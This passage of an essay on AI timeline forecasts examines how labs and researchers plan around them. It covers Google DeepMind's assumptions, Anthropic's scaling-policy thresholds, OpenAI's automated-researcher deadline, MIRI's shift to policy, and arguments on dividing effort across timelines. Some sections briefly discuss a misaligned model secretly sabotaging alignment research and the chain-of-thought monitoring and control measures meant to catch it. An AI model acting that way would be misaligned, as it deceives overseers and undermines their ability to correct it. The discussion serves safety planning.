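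Different definitions explain only part of this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters' track records are too short and mixed to justify narrowing the combined distribution much. The usual reply to an argument from disagreement is that some peers have earned more trust than others, so if one group kept predicting correctly, the rest of us should move towards its view. The existing record gives some reason to discount people who were repeatedly surprised by benchmark progress, but a good forecast of next year's scores doesn't show that someone knows what AI needs in order to take over research.

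Ord also points out that the experts themselves are uncertain. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put a 28% chance on TED-AI arriving in the present American presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on later. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would say that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since put about half their probability on the next 14 months or so. Ord can therefore no longer cite the best-known advocate of short timelines as someone with a very broad forecast, though his general point doesn't depend on one person.

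His claim that the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until events are upon us has held up better. If SAR does arrive in 2027, the AI Futures Project will have become confident roughly a year beforehand, which leaves time for an emergency response but far too little for a ten-year research programme. If 2027 passes without it, the confidence was misplaced and the forecast will have to widen again, so such a programme will still have had no useful notice.

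### The case that the next few years are unusually informative

One can argue against Ord that several explanations of AI progress have fitted the past about equally well but will soon predict different things. Growth in compute may slow from about 2028, which would show how far algorithmic progress depends on it. Either AI will take over most of Anthropic's R&D, or the work will be held up by the parts that people still do best. Forecasts have also become specific enough to be proved wrong. A year of little progress used to be weak evidence about a median forecast of 2040, but two such years would count heavily against a forecast of SAR in 2027.

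Suppose a forecaster gives two hypotheses equal probability. Under the first, AI research soon sustains itself, and SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Under the second, some bottleneck holds AI research back, and the chance is 10%. If SAR hasn't arrived by then, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to 18%. Few other observations could change a forecast this much in two years.

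Deliberately slowing AI development would make this test less informative. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, but Amodei has called for one and several other developers have supported him. If developers pause and the predicted advances haven't arrived by 2029, forecasters will have to work out whether a bottleneck or the pause was responsible.

Even a clear answer might narrow the forecast much in only one of the two cases. Suppose the first hypothesis implies transformative AI in 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and the second implies 2045, with a standard deviation of ten. The forecaster's overall standard deviation is about 11 years. Learning which hypothesis is true would cut the expected variance by 59%, from 123 to 50.5. The standard deviation would fall to one year if the first is true, but only to ten if the second is, and Ord would then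 still be right that nobody knows when transformative AI will come.

The researcher considering a theory that would take ten years to develop could still learn what they need from the evidence. Assuming normal distributions, the theory's chance of being ready in time is about 39% before the evidence arrives. If the second hypothesis turns out to be true, that chance rises to about 79%, even though the forecast is hardly any narrower.

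## How laboratories and research groups build trends into plans

Laboratories and research groups can't postpone their plans until forecasters agree, so they work with the trends they have. They can assume a trend will continue and choose work that will be useful if it does. They can set a trigger, a measured threshold, and act whenever a model reaches it. They can also use a trend to set a deadline and plan backwards from that date.

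### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind lists the assumptions behind its safety research and what follows from each.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Research choice that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Compute, data and better algorithms drove past progress and can plausibly keep growing until 2030; no rival method is close | Safeguards that fit today's training methods |
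| AI won't stop at human ability | Programs already beat people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins | AI that helps people oversee AI |
| Timelines are uncertain and may be short | Forecasts disagree widely, and technology forecasts have a poor record | "Anytime" safeguards |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models allow it | A growing share of safety work for AI |
| Ability grows fairly smoothly with its inputs | Large jumps are rare in technology, and broad benchmarks have risen steadily | Work on foreseeable abilities first |

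Google DeepMind relies heavily, for the current paradigm, on a study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues of what might stop training compute from growing fourfold a year. They looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a large network needs to process each batch of text. They concluded that these constraints need not prevent a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Someone would also have to be willing to pay for such a run.

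Publicly known training runs are so far slightly behind that trend. The largest one known in July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers would have to increase compute about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2030.

The evidence that dates are uncertain is stronger. Google DeepMind cites an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, in which the experts contradicted each other and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away.

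Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on the ratio λ/β, which has a critical value of 1. The best data come from computer chess, where Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, which includes 1. In other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Google DeepMind concludes only that runaway progress is plausible, which is enough to justify preparing for it.

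### What smooth progress allows a laboratory to postpone

The assumption of smooth progress has the largest effect on what Google DeepMind leaves out of its plans. If AI capabilities don't jump, its researchers can prepare for what the next few rounds of scaling might produce and put off work on more distant dangers until there is better evidence about them.

Google DeepMind measures the smoothness of AI progress against compute, data and research effort, not time. If AI agents double a laboratory's research effort and its models improve twice as fast, progress is still smooth by this measure. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore don't contradict the assumption that progress is smooth. The faster pace would still make the plan harder to carry out, because staff would have half as long to notice and fix a flaw.

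Evidence for the assumption comes mostly from averages over many tasks. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Lourie and colleagues later found that only 18 of 46 individual tasks followed a simple trend in experiments also led by the study's author, Samir Gadre. Google DeepMind accepts that individual abilities can appear suddenly, but thinks a laboratory can cope if these surprises are fairly small, infrequent and confined to one kind of task. Models have rarely gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step.

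It also describes a case that would be harder to handle, in which someone outside the laboratory discovers a new way of prompting or assisting a model that greatly improves its performance. Millions of users could then have an ability that nobody had tested for safety.

One of the postponed dangers is goal drift, in which a model reasons so powerfully during use that it forms new concepts and its goals change. In 2025, Google DeepMind thought models were still too poor at learning new skills on the spot for this to be a pressing risk. It cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model scored 97.5% on the original version.

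One piece of Google DeepMind's evidence for postponing work on goal drift no longer holds. A high score on puzzles doesn't show that goals will drift, though, and Google DeepMind had another reason for postponing the work, which is that transformers give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning to train efficiently. It said that researchers should keep monitoring this ability, but it didn't give a score at which work on goal drift should begin, so an assumption can fail without changing the plan.

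### Anthropic's early portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, "perhaps in the coming decade". The company expected scaling to continue but didn't know how hard alignment would be or whether existing safety methods would keep working, so it planned for a range of scenarios.

In the optimistic scenarios, the methods of the time, such as training on human feedback, would mostly be enough, and the remaining dangers would include misuse and disruption to society. In the intermediate ones, alignment would take a major scientific effort but could succeed, and Anthropic saw its main job as finding and spreading safer ways to train models. In the pessimistic ones, nobody could make very powerful AI safe, and the most useful research would prove this so that Anthropic could warn governments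 and other developers in time.

Some projects are useful across this whole range. For example, an experiment that tries to produce a deceptive model can help researchers find a fix if alignment is moderately hard and serve as a warning if alignment is hopeless. A more accurate timeline would do little to show which scenario is real, because loss and time horizons measure a model's ability rather than how it will use that ability. Faster progress would still matter when choosing projects, since it leaves less time for the research that the intermediate scenarios require.

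### From testing intervals to a research threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the protections in place, Anthropic would not release it without stronger ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, explains that the aim was partly to create "forcing functions". A company that had publicly ruled out training a certain kind of model without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them quickly.

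Anthropic chose to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, because better tools and further training can improve a model between large training runs. In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

How long effective compute takes to quadruple depends on algorithmic progress, which is poorly measured. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient a year, effective compute quadruples about every six months. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, it takes a little over four months. Anthropic knows more about its own algorithms than outsiders do. But RL makes effective compute hard to calculate even for Anthropic, because converting RL compute into an equivalent amount of pretraining requires choosing a benchmark to compare them on.

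By March 2025 Anthropic had also set thresholds for AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* mentions a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and one that would make scaling accelerate too quickly. Anthropic again used effective compute to define the second threshold. It estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold.

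Anthropic changed some of its commitments before it had to meet them. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy no longer included the detailed warning-sign tests from the original promise.

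Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, was a more thorough revision. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, along with regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also weakened its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

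### Crossing the threshold

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes the two ways Anthropic can meet the new AI R&D threshold. Either it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress relative to the baseline rate.

To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects such a doubling but hasn't yet observed it.

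METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her own reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed", as thezvi quotes her. METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner.

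Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic the same day. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but left the threshold question to the company's promised report.

Five days later, Anthropic gave an answer in a filing for investors, which had to describe the company's risks because it was about to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

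The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, not the company's future progress. But outsiders can't check the statement about future progress, because Anthropic hasn't said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its public report.

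### What a working trigger needs

A trigger needs a measure that can distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it. Benchmarks lose this ability as models reach the maximum score, as METR's older set of tasks did in 2026. The measurement for Anthropic's threshold is instead too imprecise to show when the threshold has been crossed. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores is 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold is 2. Waiting until the whole interval was above 2 would have required an estimate of about 2.5, assuming the same relative margin of error.

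Laboratories also need enough time to act. Benchmark scores come late because laboratories can only test a model after the research that produced it is finished. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing itself to rely on expectations. Even so, if the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so, which is about how long time horizons take to double at METR's latest rate.

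A trigger doesn't remove the need to forecast, because protections take time to build. Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to build the protections for a model with a 100-hour time horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it has to start when they reach about 18 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until they reach about 41 hours. Under its plan against misuse, Google DeepMind would decide when to prepare by forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous ability.

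Most importantly, someone has to carry out the planned action. Anthropic planned to record all its critical AI development once it reached the threshold, and to have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Zinner also lists ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

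Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-bounty scheme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. This suggests that a laboratory can prepare for a threshold before crossing it, at least when the task is this well defined.

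On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argues the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along by then. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

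These are real disadvantages for a company whose American rivals are often only a few months behind or ahead. It's less clear that the threshold caused them. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted proactively. He had also been calling for the industry to slow down since September, before METR finished its study.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The immediate effect is probably small, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If a new model speeds up research by 10%, a 14-day wait would lose about a day and a half of progress, and a 75-day wait about a week. The 14-day wait would matter much more if models began to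 design their own successors within days, because it would limit Anthropic to about 26 generations a year.

As AI has improved, Anthropic has taken some costly precautions, but it has also rewritten its commitments as its models approached the thresholds that would trigger them. Some of these changes were reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew how to measure an acceleration in AI research. But whatever the company's motives, outsiders have little reason to rely on a threshold that the company can revise shortly before its models reach it.

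### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set deadlines of September 2026 for the research intern it has since announced and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI described the researcher as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI probably needs faster progress on real research tasks than it has reported so far to meet its March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher. If the 50% horizon implied by its agents' published success rates keeps doubling every five months, it will grow from a little over two hours in October 2026 to about 22 hours, or nearly three working days, in March 2028. An automated researcher would presumably have to handle projects that take months. But the 22-hour estimate rests on two months of data, and progress may speed up as agents take over more of the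 work.

People can check a faster training method by running it, but for the alignment half of the goal, they may not be able to tell whether a model's research is sound. A misaligned model could sabotage the work, and Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that this would be hard to guard against because novel research is hard to verify. Monitoring might stop such a model from doing severe harm without making it try its best to align the next one. So people need a way to make the automated researcher trustworthy before it takes over alignment research, and they will have to do much of that work before March 2028.

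Google DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research, but not as the primary aim. It expects that automation will at first speed up coding, building datasets and similar tasks about equally in safety and capabilities research. If automation later speeds up capabilities research more, the company thinks developers may need to invest more in AI for safety work.

This is OpenAI's second such deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left, apparently for internal reasons and not because the trend had changed. OpenAI has kept the later deadline despite a large change in outside forecasts. The AI Futures Project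 now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but in September OpenAI still gave March 2028 as its target.

### A plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he argued that it was plausible that AI would be able to replace a leading laboratory's top researchers by 2027, and that existing plans for such a short timeline weren't adequate for the stakes. He asked others in the field for a more detailed plan.

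Hobbhahn worked backwards from two minimum requirements. Developers would have to keep the model's weights and their most important methods secure, and make sure that the first AI to substantially speed up alignment research wasn't secretly working against them. He assumed safety research would make no major breakthrough in the time available, so he prioritized methods that already partly worked.

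His first layer of measures included keeping models' chains of thought readable and faithful to their real reasoning, monitoring those thoughts and the models' actions, and developing controls that would still work if the reasoning became unreadable. He also wanted better tests, stronger security and a much deeper understanding of how models come to scheme. He put interpretability and longer-term work on overseeing superhuman AI in a second layer, which he considered important but not part of the minimum.

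The list would help the researcher with two job offers because it shows which tasks somebody has to finish if the experimental team's short timeline is right. A theory that takes ten years to develop does not belong in the first layer.

Forecasts have since moved towards Hobbhahn's date, so he has no reason to change the plan on that account. A change in training methods would damage the plan much more. If developers improve performance by training models to reason in a form people can't read, the plan loses its easiest source of evidence about what a model intends, and its controls have to work without it. Developers might do this in 2027 or in 2035, so a planner who tracks only timeline forecasts could miss it.

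### MIRI's move away from technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided that alignment research would probably not succeed before advanced AI arrived, so it tried to delay that arrival. In early 2024 it announced that public communication and policy would be its top priority, although it would continue to support some technical research.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI had become more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time. It had also become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time, long enough to find a realistic way forward. MIRI then set out a communications strategy aimed at shutting down frontier AI development (MIRI, 2024). By the end of that year, it was setting up several new teams for this work and had enough money for about two more years (MIRI,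 2024).

MIRI changed the kind of work it does because it changed its view of how much time was left. It could make that decision without a precise forecast, because it only had to believe that alignment would take longer than the time available. That could be true even of a 20-year timeline if the research needs 50 years, so a somewhat later date for transformative AI would not have been enough to reverse the decision.

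The decision also affected MIRI's staff. A commenter on the announcement wondered whether people MIRI may have hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to work that needs very different skills.

MIRI had spent years on theories of agency, the kind of research the theorists in the job example do. Its loss of confidence gives the researcher some reason to doubt that the theorists' work will be ready in time. But MIRI was pessimistic about alignment research in general, so its decision isn't a reason to join the experimental team instead. If MIRI is right, the researcher should consider a third job, in policy.

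Events since 2024 have supported MIRI's first reason more than its second. AI research has accelerated, which leaves less time for alignment unless safety work speeds up as much. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is the clearest result so far, and it is far less than an agreement between governments to stop.

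## Dividing effort while the date stays uncertain

A researcher who can't tell whether AI will take over AI research in 2027 or in 2045 still has to choose what to work on. The usual rule is to weight each timeline by its probability times its leverage, which is how much good work aimed at that timeline would do if it turned out to be right. A timeline with a 20% chance deserves more effort than one with a 60% chance if its leverage is more than three times as high.

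Most work has some value on several timelines, so to compare two jobs, the researcher would multiply each timeline's probability by the job's leverage on that timeline and add up the results. Oscar Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

### How leverage changes with the date

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought tried to estimate leverage in a "rough research note" in January 2026. They distinguish two ways to improve the future. For small changes, the total gain is roughly:

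gain = ΔP × V + P × ΔV

P is the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover. V is how good the future would be in that case, on a scale where a future after a takeover counts as zero. Alignment research mainly raises P, but its value also depends on V, because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator will probably control the future anyway. Other work, such as guarding against AI-enabled coups, raises V and is worth more when P is high.

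The note compares three scenarios, in which developers fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the first, one of today's leading American companies automates it, mostly through better software, in a world much like the present one. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but has no time to spend most of the money. By 2035, a Chinese developer might be ahead, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and governments will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

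People who favour working on short timelines point out that if AI arrives soon, few others will have had time to take up the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. They also expect a higher risk of takeover in that case, so there is more risk to reduce. MacAskill and Taylor agree that the risk is higher, because they think faster progress would follow if automation came early. AI can improve software more quickly than it can expand chip production, and developers will probably automate the faster process first. Rapid progress would widen the gap between each new model and the last one that people trusted to oversee it.

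One reason to expect less risk on short timelines is that AI that arrives soon will probably come from today's methods, which train models on human text. This may make it easier to give them human values than if developers had trained them from scratch to win strategy games.

The case for focusing on longer timelines rests largely on the growth of the effective altruism community, which by the note's estimate has been 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large after the eight years between the first two scenarios. Researchers would also understand the problem better. If progress were slower after automation, they might have time to hire large numbers of AI workers that they could control. But governments and other philanthropists would also have had longer to act, so any one person could add less.

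### Where the 30% to 50% comes from

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that V is 30% to 50% higher on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Assuming humanity had avoided an AI takeover, each guessed its chance of getting past each of four other dangers. They multiplied the four chances together because they assumed that failing to get past any one of them would make a near-best future very unlikely.

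| What has to go right | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Their values survive reflection, and they can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
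| V (the product) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor's values of V imply that the 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as the 2027 one, and MacAskill's imply 1.54 times. These ratios are fairly close, even though her values of V are four or five times as high as his.

Taylor explains how she reached her first row. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and the United States an 85% chance. She puts the risk that a tiny group then takes control at about 50% in China and 22% in the United States. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. For 2035, she thinks China is more likely to gain this advantage but an American coup is less likely, and the total falls to about 20%.

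Taylor calls her numbers in the other three rows "illegible guesses", and the result depends on them. If the last two rows were the same for 2027 and 2035, the later future would be worth only 4% more by her numbers and 6% more by MacAskill's. The note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason for a lower V on short timelines, but the first row accounts for little of the difference. Less extreme concentration, such as rule by 100 people, does affect the third row.

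By the same method, Taylor values the 2035 future 93% more than the 2045 one and MacAskill values it 58% more, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note, and correcting this reduces her 93% to about 75%.

MacAskill and Taylor warn that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have made the short timeline the most valuable. They see their main contribution as reminding readers that V matters at all. That seems right, since the 30% to 50% range is too fragile for anyone to base a career choice on.

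### The break-even point

Suppose a researcher could lower the probability of a takeover by one percentage point if developers automate AI R&D in 2035. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, aiming at 2027 is better only if the researcher could lower the probability by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points there. More generally:

reduction needed in 2027 = reduction in 2035 × (V₂₀₃₅ / V₂₀₂₇) × (p₂₀₃₅ / p₂₀₂₇)

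Here p is the probability of each scenario. If 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the researcher would need a reduction of 2.6 to 3 points. If 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, about half a point is enough.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast, which puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down, is closest to the last case. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031. Someone with that forecast would put a lot of probability between the note's first two scenarios and need another scenario with its own guesses about V.

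These disagreements about probability change the break-even point about sixfold, while the difference between Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios changes it by less than a fifth. The largest unknown is how much one person can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. The 2027 scenario has also become harder to influence since the note appeared, because its deadline was almost two years away then and is about one year away now. A researcher who starts today has roughly half as long to achieve the same reduction.

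### Why people with the same forecast should do different work

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass the test for short timelines. They are less convinced that funders would, because organisations couldn't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build up organisations gradually and perhaps pay for AI labour, which they could expand much faster than a human workforce. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders who want to prevent a takeover focus on timelines closer to 2035. For work that raises V, they tentatively recommend aiming for even later dates, such as 2045, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

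This is consistent with Cook and Corlouer's spending model, in which short timelines call for faster spending. A dollar may do less good in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, but it does no good if it is still unspent when AI takes over.

Delaney argues that people should specialise even if they all hold the same forecast, with someone already at a leading AI company or in a key government post focusing more on very short timelines and a high-school student on longer ones. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for leverage.

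| Timeline | Probability | Researcher's leverage | Researcher's weight | Student's leverage | Student's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Long | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.5 |

The researcher should give most weight to the short timeline and the student should give most weight to the long one, and they don't need to agree on the date to do this.

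The choice of which timelines to prepare for also depends on how likely people think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may believe that if it does happen, it will probably be on an unusually short timeline, when nobody is ready, and so focus on short timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may expect humanity to survive only if AI arrives late, and focus on late dates because effort has some chance of success there. Delaney lists both arguments, which can lead two people with identical timelines to prepare for different dates.

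Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which the forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, that date was in 2029. In Ord's, it is around 2033 if his distribution is roughly lognormal. Delaney acknowledges that a single percentile is only a shortcut, because in principle people should weigh the effects of their work on every timeline.

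The researcher with two job offers falls between the two people in the table. With a new doctorate, they could contribute to the experimental team within months, but they have most of a career ahead to benefit from a long investment. The theorists' offer looks poor on a short timeline if a half-finished theory is worthless.

### Leaving a theory for AI to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that a half-finished theory has value even if timelines are short, because people could prompt a capable model to continue the work. Without that start, they would have to rely more on the model's own judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which people might need decades to make useful on their own.

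Its importance depends on how much of the value AI can recover when the theory isn't finished in time. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied about a one in four chance that a theory needing ten years of work would be ready in time. If the finished theory is worth 100 and an unfinished one is worth nothing, the expected value is 25. If AI can recover a tenth of the value when the theory is unfinished, the expected value rises to 32.5. If it can recover half, the expected value rises to 62.5.

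Nikola Jurkovic replied that a company's AI systems will work on a theory only if its managers, or the systems they defer to, choose it. He concluded that theorists should try to earn credibility now and agree on how their work would help. He also thought they should prepare to supervise AI agents and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. Wentworth disagreed about the managers' role. Several companies sell access to nearly equal models, so he expected outside researchers to be able to prompt a leading model to do whatever they liked.

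Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would last, because a company whose AI speeds up its research has reason to keep more compute for itself. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might withdraw their best models from public use for fear of cyberattacks, or sell them only to large customers. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could also mean using a much weaker model. METR's study gives some support to these worries, since the faster progress it found at Anthropic depended partly on models that the public had never used. The theorists would be safer if they agreed on access to such models with the companies before they needed it.

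The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that an unfinished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines probably reduce the value of such research tenfold. The research also takes time away from work on current models or policy. He worried that a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas, and suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do.

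Others asked whether people could trust the AI that continues the work. This is the hardest objection, because the theorists would face the same risk of undetected sabotage as OpenAI would with its planned automated researcher. Models also did poorly on philosophical arguments in METR's tests, which is another reason for doubt.

One commenter suggested that, if AI help is coming soon, it would be most useful to hand over a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it could ever work. Theorists who accepted this would do the hardest part first and write down how to recognise a correct answer, which would also help human successors. Nesov's argument therefore gives theorists a reason to reorder their work, but it makes that work competitive on short timelines only if AI can recover a large share of its value.

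### Whether finer forecasts are worth the attention

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) argues that most revisions to forecasts don't help anyone decide what to do. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. She thinks a plan is probably bad if every small revision matters to it, and that a pause would be worth seeking whether AI arrived in three years or ten.

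She also describes people who abandon a project that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for a quicker project, which is often a worse one. They treat the median date as a deadline and forget the good their project would do before that date and, if AI comes late, after it. Suppose one project yields 2, 4 and 8 units of good in 2027, 2028 and 2029, while a quicker one yields 3 each year. If AI makes both useless at the end of 2028, each will have yielded 6 units. If that happens a year later, the slower project will have yielded 14 units and the quicker one 9.

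Ord describes a similar mistake of his own in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would probably be in time.

A forum user called tlevin replied to Elmore with a list of decisions that better forecasts would improve. Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, and whether the people who make them will remember what campaigners said in 2025. Individuals need to know whether they have time for graduate school. Funders have to decide when to spend their money, and technical researchers need to know how closely the first transformative models will resemble today's. tlevin added that empirical forecasts had also persuaded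 people in government to take AI seriously.

Elmore answered that the real disagreement was about who needs persuading and how. She thinks talk of imminent AI creates panic and invites quibbles about the forecast. But she accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

Even a campaign for a pause may depend on dates. Another commenter, calebp, asked how soon alarming incidents would happen and how quickly campaigners should spend their money. David Kristoffersson cited Carl Shulman's argument that asking for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replied that nobody can time it that well and that public support for a pause grows as people discuss it. If she is right, campaigners can start at once whatever the forecast, but they need to know when to campaign if doing so uses up goodwill.

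The AI researcher Neel Nanda took a middle position, which fits the evidence best. He thought the differences between two, five and 20 years matter for decisions, but finer distinctions often don't. Most of tlevin's examples are coarse distinctions. Cook likewise found that a funder gains little from a small change in credence. So forecasters have little reason to argue about whether AI will arrive in 2036 or 2038. But when Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027, it fell in the current US presidential term instead of the next one, which would give anyone choosing which politicians to approach a reason to respond.

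For technical researchers, tlevin's last question may matter more than the date, as Wentworth also thought.

### Keeping options open

Delaney thinks it is easier to start with plans for short timelines and switch later than to do the reverse, because if AI turns out to be far off, there will be time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years no matter how much money people spend on it at the end. MacAskill and Taylor also warn that putting off all long-term work has downsides.

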